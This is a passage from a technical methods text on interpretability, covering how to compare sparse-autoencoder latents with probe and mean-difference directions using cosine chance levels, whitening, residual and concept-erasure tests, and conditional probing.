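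Random dictionaries are also useful controls for steering. When Xiao and Wilson tried to change a model's output, they gave random dictionaries the same selection budget as trained ones. In an experiment on emotion labels, the trained directions beat the strongest control by about 8% of the largest possible effect. In a card game, the strongest random control had a larger effect than the trained directions.

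The last comparison trains an SAE on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Different words still produce different activations in such a network, so the SAE can have latents for particular words. If every positive prompt in the running example contains the word "Question", one of these latents could have an AUROC of 1.0. If the search scores as high on the untrained network as on the trained one, the score is no evidence that training produced a representation of the concept. The latent may still be a real feature of the trained model, because a trained network also has to represent words. But the claim that it represents the concept then needs other support, such as positives that do not share a word.

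A linear probe on the activations is a different kind of baseline. It usually beats a single latent, as earlier examples showed, so it is fairer to compare it with a probe on many latents. In the 113-task comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, probes on latents sometimes outperformed probes on activations on individual tasks but had no consistent advantage.

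## Measuring the angle between the two directions

A latent may predict the label on separate data, and predict it better than other sets of directions, yet still point almost anywhere relative to the labelled direction. Researchers usually report the angle between the two as a cosine. The cosine is quick to compute but easy to misread, because it depends on which vectors they compare and because almost any two vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

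### Which vectors to compare

One can compute four cosines by pairing the encoder direction $e_j$ or the decoder direction $f_j$ with the probe weights $w$ or the mean difference $v$. The pairs most alike in role are the encoder direction and the probe weights, which are both used to read from activations, and the decoder direction and the mean difference, which are both used to write to them.

Each cosine also depends on the coordinates. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, by replacing $x$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. A vector that writes changes in the same way as the activations. A vector that reads has to change in the opposite way, so that it still gives every example the same score:

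$$v' = \Sigma^{-1/2} v, \qquad w' = \Sigma^{1/2} w$$

For two vectors that read, the cosine after whitening is

$$\cos(e_j', w') = \frac{e_j^{\top} \Sigma\, w}{\sqrt{e_j^{\top} \Sigma\, e_j}\,\sqrt{w^{\top} \Sigma\, w}}$$

This is the correlation between the two scores, so a researcher can compute it by scoring a large sample of text with both vectors, without inverting a matrix.

Whitening also removes the disagreement between the two labelled directions. A linear discriminant has $w \propto \Sigma^{-1}v$, so $w'$ and $v'$ point the same way and the four cosines reduce to two. The table gives all six values for the four-point example, with $\Sigma$ computed from all four points. (The probe direction (1, 1) happens to be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$ there.)

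| Comparison | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and probe weights | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Encoder and mean difference | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Decoder and mean difference | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Decoder and probe weights | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Encoder and either labelled direction, whitened | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Decoder and either labelled direction, whitened | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Latent B is unrelated to the labelled direction in some rows and a close match in others. Someone who reports only one number can pick whichever suits their argument, so it is safest to report the full set. If there is room for only two, the raw like-with-like pairs are the most informative.

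The cosine between the latent's encoder and decoder also belongs in the report. For B it is 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees, which accounts for the whole difference in angle to $v$ between its encoder (53 degrees) and its decoder (90 degrees). *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) discards latents for which this cosine is 0.1 or less. In its SAEs the values formed two well-separated clusters, so the exact cut-off made little difference. For a latent in the lower cluster, "the direction of the latent" has no clear meaning.

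Some detectors imply another labelled direction. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) scores an activation by its cosine with the positive class mean minus its cosine with the negative class mean. This amounts to scaling both means to length one before subtracting them. In the four-point example, the resulting direction has a cosine of only 0.36 with $v$, although both directions come from the same two means.

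### The chance level

Take any fixed unit vector and a random one in $d$ dimensions. Rotate the space so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the random vector. Its $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and none is special, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between a random direction and any given vector has a standard deviation of 0.021. About 95% of random directions therefore have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04 with that vector. Because a near-zero cosine is expected by chance, a latent being almost orthogonal to the probe is not a notable result.

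Searching through more vectors raises the largest cosine expected by chance. In 2,304 dimensions, the largest absolute cosine is about 0.086 among 16,384 random vectors and about 0.093 among 65,536. If the decomposition of $v$ has 100 equal shifts, each latent has a cosine of 0.1, just above the 0.086 expected from 16,384 random vectors. With more than about 134 equal shifts, a latent would fall below that level even though it is part of the labelled direction.

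Liu and colleagues use a stricter threshold. They wanted to know whether the latents in their SAE for Gemma-2-2B had neighbours that were closer than chance, and took a bound from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{12 \ln F}{D}}$$

With $F$ = 65,536 latents and $D$ = 2,304 dimensions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.24. It is much higher than 0.093 partly because it covers all of the roughly two billion pairs of latents, and partly because it is a cautious bound, since the largest cosine among that many random pairs would be about 0.13. The average similarity between a latent and its chosen neighbours exceeded 0.24 over a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the neighbourhoods are unlikely to have arisen by chance in a high-dimensional space.

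That conclusion seems right, but exceeding chance is a weak test. Among the listed neighbours, a latent described as responding to medical test results has a cosine of 0.44 with one described as responding to punctuation that marks pauses, while a latent for anger and one for profanity have a cosine of 0.20. The descriptions come from a public database and may be shallow, but ranking these pairs by cosine would put the pair less related in meaning first.

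### Why real activations need an empirical null

The calculation so far assumes that all directions are equally likely, but in real activations they aren't. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) treated SAE features as a cloud of points and found that the cloud is wider in some directions than others. Its variances follow a power law, which is steepest in the middle layers, where interpretability researchers often work.

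Two unrelated vectors that both lean towards the widest directions will have larger cosines than $1/\sqrt{d}$ suggests. If the variances along the main axes are $\lambda_i$, the standard deviation of the cosine between two independent draws is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Suppose that 10 of the 2,304 directions have a variance of 100 and the rest have a variance of 1. The standard deviation of the cosine rises from 0.021 to 0.097. A cosine of 0.1, which is nearly five standard deviations from zero by the simple formula, would then be only about one. The researcher therefore needs a null distribution (the cosines to expect if the two directions are unrelated) computed from the same activations and the same dictionary.

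One source is the rest of the dictionary. She takes, for example, 500 latents that are active about as often as the candidate on general text, computes the absolute cosine of each with $v$, and counts how many exceed the candidate's. She matches for firing rate because a frequently active latent can change its mean value more between two classes than a rare one can, so frequent latents tend to have larger cosines with any mean difference. If three of the 500 score higher, $p$ is 4/501, or 0.008. This test works only if she chose the candidate for a reason other than its cosine, such as its description. If she chose it for its cosine, it will score higher than all 500 because of how she chose it.

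In that case she can run the permutation test with the highest cosine as the score. Under shuffled labels, the mean difference is just noise with covariance $\Sigma$ multiplied by $1/n_+ + 1/n_-$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the class sizes, so it varies most in the same directions as the activations.

Beating this null shows that $v$ is more than noise, which is often not in doubt. A harder test uses differences between arbitrary groups of real texts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of work on the geometry of concepts, built categories from unrelated words, with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" in one and "sandwich", "yo-yo" and "plank" in another. An SAE study could split its texts into similarly meaningless groups, compute the mean difference between them and find the closest latent. Texts about different things differ in real ways, so some latent may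 match quite well. If the best cosine for such groups is usually 0.4, then 0.45 for sycophancy is weak evidence of a match.

### What orthogonality leaves open

Researchers sometimes take a right angle between two directions to mean that the directions carry separate information. Whether they do depends on the data. If $p$ and $q$ are two directions, the covariance between the scores $p \cdot x$ and $q \cdot x$ is

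$$p^{\top} \Sigma\, q$$

The projections of activations onto two perpendicular directions are guaranteed to be uncorrelated only if the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that activations vary equally in all directions.

The concept-and-format example has the opposite extreme. On the labelled set, where $F$ always equals $A$ and half the examples are positive, the covariance matrix is

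$$\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{4}(a + f)(a + f)^{\top}$$

The scores along $a$ and $f$ then have a covariance of 1/4, and each has a variance of 1/4, so their correlation is 1, even though the cosine between the two directions is 0. If the concept and the format occurred independently in the dataset, the correlation would be 0 and the cosine would still be 0. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the angle whether the concept and the format occur together or independently in her dataset.

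Scores along two directions can be uncorrelated even when the angle between the directions is small. For example, the directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but the scores along them are uncorrelated if the two coordinates are uncorrelated and the second has 100 times the variance of the first. Variance differences of that size between directions are plausible in real activations.

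Zero correlation is weaker than independence, which requires that knowing one score give no information about the other. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) consider a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a concept direction $c$. They prove that, in three or more dimensions, neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other, so a classifier orthogonal to a concept can still depend on it.

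Two directions can be orthogonal without their scores being independent. For example, if activations are drawn uniformly from the surface of a unit sphere, any two coordinate axes are at right angles and the scores along them are uncorrelated. But the squared coordinates add up to 1, so a score near 1 on one axis forces the score on the other to be near 0.

This example uses their construction to produce independent scores along two directions that are not orthogonal. Let $c$ = (1, 0, 0) and $w$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which have a cosine of 0.6. The first two coordinates of four equally likely activations are (0.6, −0.2), (0.6, −0.7), (−0.6, 0.7) and (−0.6, 0.2), and the third coordinate brings each activation to length one. The scores are 0.6, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.6 along $c$, and 0.2, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.2 along $w$. Every combination occurs once, so the scores are independent.

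Both examples concern scores along directions. A latent also has a threshold and is usually inactive, so its activity can depart even further from its geometry. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare the cosine between two decoder directions with the latents' co-activation, which for values $z_j$ and $z_k$ is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

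They prove that neither quantity constrains the other, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation exactly. It takes one small construction for each extreme:

- Cosine 1, co-activation 0. Every activation lies along one direction $g$, with length 1 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half. One latent responds only to the short activations and another only to the long ones. Both write $g$, and they are never active together.
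- Cosine 0, co-activation 1. Every activation is a multiple of $g_1 + g_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are at right angles. One latent writes $g_1$ and the other writes $g_2$, always with the same value.

The second construction is the labelled set of the running example under another name, since every positive activation there is $a + f$.

Feature splitting gives intermediate cases. In an idealised model by Suvorikova and colleagues, one SAE has a single latent, and another SAE splits that latent's activations among several latents with the same decoder direction. If four latents each take an equal share of the activations, each has a decoder cosine of 1 with the original but a co-activation of only 0.5.

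Co-activation has its own chance level, because the formula does not subtract the means. Two independent on/off latents have a co-activation of 0.5 if each is active on half the inputs, and 0.01 if each is active on 1% of them. For latents that are often active, the ordinary correlation is easier to interpret.

There is some evidence that a latent can detect a concept reasonably well even when its decoder direction is arbitrary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a fully trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one whose decoder directions stayed frozen while the rest trained. The SAE with the frozen decoder explained only 43% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the fully trained one. But on a test of how well a single latent detects a concept, it scored 0.669, against 0.721 for the fully trained one. If the frozen directions were random, even the closest of the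 65,536 would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with any labelled direction chosen beforehand.

### Cosine by rank

In the steering study by Liu and colleagues, the cosines fell roughly exponentially with rank, which looks like strong evidence that a statistical ranking and a probe have found the same thing. They made these comparisons for two models and three tasks, ranking latents in four ways: by the difference in mean activity between the classes, by the difference in how often a latent is active, by both together, and by mutual information with the model's behaviour. A few latents had low ranks but high cosines, which Liu and colleagues attribute to feature splitting.

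The decomposition of $v$ predicts most of this. In the simplest case, with orthonormal decoders, a latent's cosine with the mean difference is proportional to $\Delta_k$, the change in its mean value. Plotting the cosine against the latents' rank by $\Delta_k` therefore gives the sorted list of $\Delta_k$ divided by a constant, which must fall. The curve would also fall with shuffled labels, though from a much lower starting point. Its steepness shows how the class difference is spread over the dictionary.

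Liu and colleagues mention in an appendix that the mean-difference rule departs from the trend on several tasks. This doesn't fit the argument, which applies most directly to that rule. The reason could be that they compared latents with probe weights rather than with the mean difference, or that real decoder directions overlap. A useful control would be to train the probe on half of the examples, rank the latents on the other half, and repeat both with shuffled labels.

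The steering results give only mixed support to the link Liu and colleagues draw between similarity to the probe and steering. In Gemma-2-2B, adding the probe direction itself hardly changed how often the model followed its context over its memorised knowledge (42.4%, against 41.1% without steering), while latents chosen by the four rules raised the rate to 58 to 60%. In Llama-2-7B, adding the probe direction raised the rate from 38.1% to 65.4%.

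### The case for a different inner product

A cosine is only as meaningful as the inner product behind it, and Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that nothing in a language model's training singles out the usual one. In its last step, the model multiplies a vector $\lambda$ for the context by a vector $\gamma$ for each word in its vocabulary:

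$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{context}) \propto \exp(\lambda^{\top}\gamma)$$

Replacing every $\gamma$ by $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves all the probabilities the same but can change the angles between directions. For example, if $A$ stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 3, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine goes from 0 to 0.8.

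Park and colleagues choose an inner product by adding a principle: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be orthogonal. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are independent. This leads them to

$$\langle \gamma_1, \gamma_2 \rangle_C = \gamma_1^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma_2$$

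which they call the causal inner product. It is the ordinary inner product after whitening by the covariance of the word vectors. Like the whitening described above, it unites reading and writing: one formula turns the direction that measures a concept into the direction that changes it. In LLaMA-2-7B, most of the 27 concepts they tried were nearly orthogonal under this product, apart from related groups such as verb forms and languages. *When Language Representations Interact* applies the same idea to 28 pairs of languages in three models and finds the language directions largely separable.

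There is good reason to whiten in SAE studies too. If the cosine between two vectors is high only because both have large components along a few high-variance directions, whitening will reduce it and return the chance level to roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$.

This approach requires an additional choice. The principle of Park and colleagues leaves $d$ numbers undetermined, and they set all of them to 1, acknowledging that they have no principle for doing so. Their argument also covers only the last step of the model, not the intermediate layers where most SAEs operate. For those layers, a researcher has to choose between the covariance of word vectors, of activations on general text, or of activations within each class. With few examples, she must also choose how strongly to regularise it, as with the linear discriminant. Each choice changes the cosine, so trying several and keeping the best is another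 form of selection.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises the more basic objection that whitening makes nearly everything orthogonal. After whitening, words for joy spread around zero on the sadness axis, though one might expect them to be negative because joy and sadness are opposites. The nonsense categories gave the same result as real ones, and so did an untrained model's word vectors. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly orthogonal to each other, and any invented scheme of categories would then show the predicted right angles. Real models have far more words than dimensions, but high dimensionality brings them close to the same result. The published version calls the findings "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Orthogonality after whitening is therefore poor evidence about what a model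 has learned. A defender could answer that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the two concepts are separable and ought to be orthogonal, but the results for nonsense categories and untrained vectors don't depend on that example.

The usual inner product also has some theoretical support. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) show that in a simplified model of next-word prediction, gradient descent, the usual training method, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal under this inner product. The training process may therefore determine the angles even though the training objective does not. However, the simplified model leaves out most of a real network, and they checked only some of its predictions on LLaMA-2.

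Another option, described by Suvorikova and colleagues, is to compare how two decoder directions change the model's output. For small changes, this gives the cosine between $Jf_j$ and $Jf_k$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to changes in the activation. This cosine can be very different from the ordinary one. For example, if the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have opposite effects even though their ordinary cosine is 0.98. Measuring such effects properly requires intervening on the model.

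None of these arguments shows which inner product is right for an intermediate layer. A reasonable compromise is to treat the raw cosines as the main result and add whitened cosines, using a covariance estimated on general text and fixed in advance.

### How to read the result

The table below groups cosines by the claim they are meant to support. "Near zero" means inside the empirical null. "High" means 0.7 or more, the threshold that Paulo and Belrose, and later *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, use to match latents from different SAEs. This threshold is a convention with little theory behind it. In the running example, the concept latent and the format latent each have a cosine of 0.707 with the labelled direction, just above the threshold.

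| Cosine | Identity | Corroboration | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Expected if the two are the same variable, but not sufficient. The latent may cover only some positives, or both directions may include the same confound. | Counts only if nobody used the labels to choose the latent. Otherwise the search could have produced it. | Leaves less room for new information, but at 0.7 half of the latent's squared length still lies outside the labelled direction. |
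| Middling | The latent is probably one component of the labelled direction. A noisy labelled direction would give the same value, so compare it with directions from two halves of the data. | Modest support for a latent chosen without labels. Its position in the null matters more than the size of the cosine. | Undecided until one removes the labelled direction and scores the latent again. |
| Near zero | Evidence against identity if both like-with-like pairs are near zero. | No support from the angle. Agreement on new data could still provide some. | No evidence of novelty, because the two scores may be perfectly correlated. |

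A latent's encoder and decoder can fall in different rows. Before its threshold is applied, latent B's activation has a correlation of 0.83 with the probe's scores, but its decoder is at right angles to the mean difference. B therefore reads much the same thing as the probe but writes something else. These measurements show that B and the labelled direction are not identical, but they don't show whether B carries any information about the concept that the labelled direction lacks.

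## Removing the labelled direction and testing what remains

The residual test is one way to check whether latent B adds anything to the mean difference. It removes the labelled direction from the activations and scores the latent again. In the four-point example, each positive equals one of the negatives plus $v$ = (4, 3), so removing the component along $v$ moves both classes onto the same two points, (−0.48, 0.64) and (1.2, −1.6). B's AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5, as any other detector's would, so B adds nothing to $v$ on these points. But $v$ was computed from the same four points, and the result can change on other data.

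### Running the test

The researcher first freezes the latent, including its sign and threshold. She then takes these steps:

1. Compute the labelled direction on a fitting set that shares no examples with the test set, and scale it to length one. Call it $u$.
2. Subtract from each test activation its projection on $u$, which gives $x' = x - (u \cdot x)\,u$.
3. Recompute the latent from $x'$ with its original encoder.
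4. Compare its AUROC on the test set before and after the removal.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with random directions, and with the labelled direction for another concept.

Before the threshold applies, the latent's value is

$$e_j \cdot x' + b_j = e_j \cdot x + b_j - (e_j \cdot u)(u \cdot x)$$

Removing $u$ therefore changes the score only through the overlap between $u$ and the encoder direction, and the decoder has no effect. If the encoder direction is orthogonal to $u$, the score stays the same, even though it may be correlated with $u \cdot x$.

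Removing random directions shows how much damage any edit of this size would do. Removing a single random direction among thousands of dimensions changes almost nothing, so she should remove enough of them to move the activations as far, on average, as removing $u$ does. Removing the other concept's direction is a stricter control, because directions computed from real texts often share components such as length or tone. If removing a politeness direction degrades a sycophancy latent as much as removing the sycophancy direction does, the drop is weak evidence of anything specific to sycophancy.

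### One latent, two verdicts

In the concept-and-format example, $x = A\,a + F\,f$ and the labelled direction is $u = (a + f)/\sqrt{2}$. Subtracting the projection leaves

$$x' = \frac{A - F}{2}\,(a - f)$$

so the concept latent, which reads along $a$, now has the value $(A - F)/2$ before its threshold. On the labelled set $A$ always equals $F$. Nothing remains, and the latent looks redundant.

Now suppose that the concept and the format vary independently in the test data, each present in half the examples. The positives are split evenly between values of 1/2 and 0, and the negatives between 0 and −1/2. The positive has the higher value in three of the four possible pairings and ties in the fourth, so the AUROC is 0.875.

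| AUROC for the concept | Labelled set | Independent data |
|---|---|---|
| Concept latent, before removal | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Concept latent, after removal | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Format latent, before removal | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Format latent, after removal | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The verdict depends on the test data, which have to break the confound, and breaking it slightly is not enough. If the format matches the label in a share $c$ of each class, the concept latent's AUROC after removal is $1 - c^2/2$. At $c$ = 0.9 this is only 0.595, although the latent detects the concept perfectly. (The next section deals with how to build suitable data.)

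The last row of the table shows that the format latent, which originally has no relation to the concept on independent data, is negatively related to it after the removal. A researcher who chose the sign again at this stage would get an AUROC of 0.875 for the format latent, the same as for the concept latent. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that removal can mix features in this way even under favourable conditions. They assume that the concept and a correlated feature occupy separate coordinates, and that the concept's coordinates alone separate the classes perfectly. A probe that maximises the gap between the classes will still give weight to the other feature if that feature helps to separate the examples nearest the boundary. Projecting out the probe's direction then mixes the two features.

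### Why removing one direction rarely removes a concept

The result also depends on the type of labelled direction. If $v$ is the difference between the class means and $u$ is $v$ scaled to length one, removing $u$ makes the class means equal along every direction $e_j$, because $e_j \cdot v - (e_j \cdot u)(u \cdot v) = 0$. On new examples from the same source, almost any latent will then score near chance before its threshold is applied, whatever it represents.

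Subtracting a probe's weights does not have this effect. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the best probe, (1, −0.8), had an AUROC of 0.88. After it is removed, a new probe trained on what remains still reaches 0.63. A latent can therefore pass the residual test when the probe is removed but fail it when the mean difference from the same data is removed.

Error in estimating the labelled direction also leaves part of the concept in the activations after removal. Suppose a latent lies exactly on the underlying concept direction, the class means are 3 standard deviations apart, and the activations vary equally in all directions within each class. The latent's AUROC is 0.98. If the estimated labelled direction has a cosine of $\rho$ with the underlying one, removing it reduces the separation to $3\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$. With the cosines estimated earlier for one English dataset, 0.93 for the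 mean difference and 0.72 for a probe, the latent's AUROC would still be 0.78 and 0.93 respectively, even though the latent and the labelled direction represent the same variable. A simple check is to compute a second labelled direction from separate examples and test it as if it were a latent. If its AUROC also stays well above chance, the removal was incomplete.

Researchers who want to remove a concept more thoroughly often use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the data to remove the directions the classifier used, and repeats until no new classifier beats guessing the majority class. *Null It Out* tested this on word vectors, where a linear classifier could initially distinguish male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35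 rounds, linear classification accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

INLP works as intended only if each classifier's direction belongs to the concept. Otherwise, each round also removes other information. In the two-coordinate example, a second round would leave nothing, and Kumar and colleagues prove that enough rounds can destroy all the information in a representation. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection based on the class means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the rest of the space less.

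*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) and proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because, with a convex loss, a classifier's average loss on a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. If the class means are equal, a linear classifier's average scores are too, and always predicting that average score does at least as well as the classifier.

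Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least in mean square. For two classes, its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x - \mu)}{w \cdot v}\,v, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}v$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the fitting data. LEACE thus reads the concept with the discriminant direction and subtracts it along the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example with classes of equal size, the mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for projecting out the mean difference. LEACE does this by keeping the part of the first coordinate that the second can predict.

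The guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the erased concept holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, and it does not cover nonlinear detectors. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), Kiepura, Ash and colleagues used LEACE to remove information about language from the embeddings of Swiss legal texts. A linear probe's AUROC on new documents fell from 0.999 to 0.577, but a neural network still reached 0.923. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) reports that the predictions of a multiclass linear model can leak an erased concept even when a binary classifier's cannot.

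The guarantee also does not apply within subgroups. Suppose the format matches the label in 90% of each class, so that the mean difference is $a + 0.8f$. Removing this direction makes the class means equal, but the concept latent then has an AUROC of 0.19 on the whole set and 1.0 within each format. (Equal means do not imply an AUROC of 0.5, since AUROC depends on ranks.) He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for two associated binary labels in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. An eraser cannot equalise the means for one label both overall and within each value of the other without also destroying the linear signal for the other. In their experiments on hospital X-rays, LEACE removed the overall linear signal for whether a patient had a chest tube, but the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A researcher who knows the prompt formats should therefore also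 score the latent within each one.

Even removing exactly the right direction can leave the concept predictable. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) imagine a language in which "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Removing the direction for grammatical number would still leave the number predictable from the verb, and hiding it completely would require removing the verb too. They break this correlation by pairing the concept component of one activation with the remaining component of another. A residual test could do the same by replacing each activation's projection on $u$ with that of a randomly chosen example.

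### Amnesic probing and its controls

Amnesic probing measures how removal affects the model's behaviour. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from the final layer of the language model BERT, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. Probes could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing the majority class, yet removing this information raised word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did lower accuracy, from 94.1% to 61.9%.

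The first control removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. For parts of speech, accuracy after this removal was still 89.7%, so most of the accuracy lost by removing the part-of-speech directions was specific to that property. The second control gives the true labels back to the model and retrains its output layer. If performance doesn't recover, the removal took away more than the property.

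*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments and showed why the random control matters. INLP had to remove 779 directions to erase dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, and accuracy fell to 8.7%. Removing 779 random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used those labels. The same problem occurred with fine-grained parts of speech. Projecting out class means removed only 41 directions for dependency labels and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. In all three experiments, removing the property with class means or LEACE lowered accuracy more than the random control did.

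The removal method also affects the apparent size of an effect. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B, fitting each layer's eraser after editing the layers before it. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method. They attribute this difference to collateral damage. Random removal left the loss at 0.69. A latent's drop after a crude removal may also overstate how much it shares with the labelled direction.

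### The reverse test

The residual test has a mirror image, which removes the latent and retrains the probe. One subtracts the latent's contribution from each activation,

$$x^{(-j)} = x - z_j f_j$$

trains a new probe on the edited fitting set, and scores it on the edited test set. If the new probe does as well as the old one, the activations contain the concept, or something that goes with it, outside this latent.

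The result again depends on the test data. In the concept-and-format example, removing the concept latent leaves $F\,f$. A probe retrained on the labelled set then learns the format and has an AUROC of 1.0 on that set, which makes the latent look unnecessary. On independent data, the original labelled direction scores 0.875 and the retrained probe 0.5, so everything that transferred to the new data came from the concept latent.

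A probe can also recover because the removal was ineffective. Kiepura and colleagues trained an SAE on document embeddings and chose 32 latents related to the documents' language. After they projected out the 32 decoder directions, a linear probe for language still had an AUROC of 0.998, because other, correlated directions still carried the language. When they instead used LEACE to remove all linear information about the activations' positions along the same 32 directions, the probe's AUROC was 0.616. Researchers should therefore try both kinds of removal before concluding that the probe doesn't need the latent.

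Kiepura and colleagues instead wanted to remove a confound without having labels for it. They grouped the embeddings into clusters, ranked the latents by how informative their activity was about the clusters, and erased the top 32 directions. Using the SAE's directions helped, since erasing 32 random directions from outside the SAE left the AUROC at 0.819. But the ranking added little, because erasing 32 randomly chosen SAE directions gave 0.630. Removing principal components until the embeddings had moved equally far gave 0.600, although it improved the retrieval of matching documents slightly less. So the experiment doesn't show that the SAE isolated language especially well.

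A similar approach could help clean up a labelled direction. If someone recognises the format latent by reading its top passages and ablates it before computing the mean difference, the labelled direction in the running example becomes $a$. Kiepura and colleagues cite SHIFT, an existing method in which people pick out a classifier's unwanted features to be ablated. Clustering the labelled set would not work here, because a cluster that follows the format also follows the concept.

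### Adding the latent to a regression

Instead of editing the activations, a researcher can test whether the latent improves predictions that already use the labelled direction's score, $s = u \cdot x$. She fits two logistic regressions for the probability $p$ that an example is positive:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s \qquad \text{and} \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 s + \gamma_2 z_j$$

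The latent's contribution is how much the second model lowers the average log loss on held-out examples. The encoder runs only on ordinary activations, which avoids several of the problems with editing. Knockoffs address a similar question, but here the latent has to add information beyond a single score rather than beyond all the other latents.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the general form. For a baseline $B$ and a representation $R$, they measure

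$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where $\mathrm{Perf}$ is a probe's held-out performance and the zero fills the place of the missing representation. The more common comparison, $\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$, penalises $R$ for lacking what $B$ already provides. Suppose the labelled direction detects 90% of the positives, the latent detects only the other 10%, and neither gives false alarms. Their AUROCs are 0.95 and 0.55, so the latent looks useless by comparison, but together they reach 1.0. In the language model RoBERTa, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers by the common measure. By theirs, the part that the input word vectors did not already supply lasted much deeper into the network.

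In the running example, the labelled direction predicts the labelled set perfectly, so the latent adds nothing. On independent data, $s$ is proportional to $A + F$. Half the examples have exactly one of the two ingredients, and the first model can only guess on these, so its loss averages 0.5 bits per example over the whole dataset. Adding the concept latent removes this loss, but so does adding the format latent, because the regression can subtract $F$ from $A + F$ to recover $A$. In that case $\gamma_2$ is negative, because the format latent helps only by correcting the labelled direction. A researcher who claims that a latent detects the concept should therefore require $\gamma_2$ to be positive.

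### Misleading results

Edited activations can lie outside the range on which the SAE was trained, which can make its latents misleading. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) gave an SAE for Gemma 2 2B a mean-difference vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The most active latent had a value of 95.0, but a vector of zeros gave the same latent a value of 89.1. Ordinary activations have a large negative component along this latent's direction, which the encoder's bias of 86.2 cancels. Subtracting one class mean from the other removed that component, so the bias alone activated the latent.

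Setting the projection on $u$ to zero can do the same to any latent whose encoder overlaps with $u$. Setting it to its average value is safer:

$$x' = x - \big(u \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,u$$

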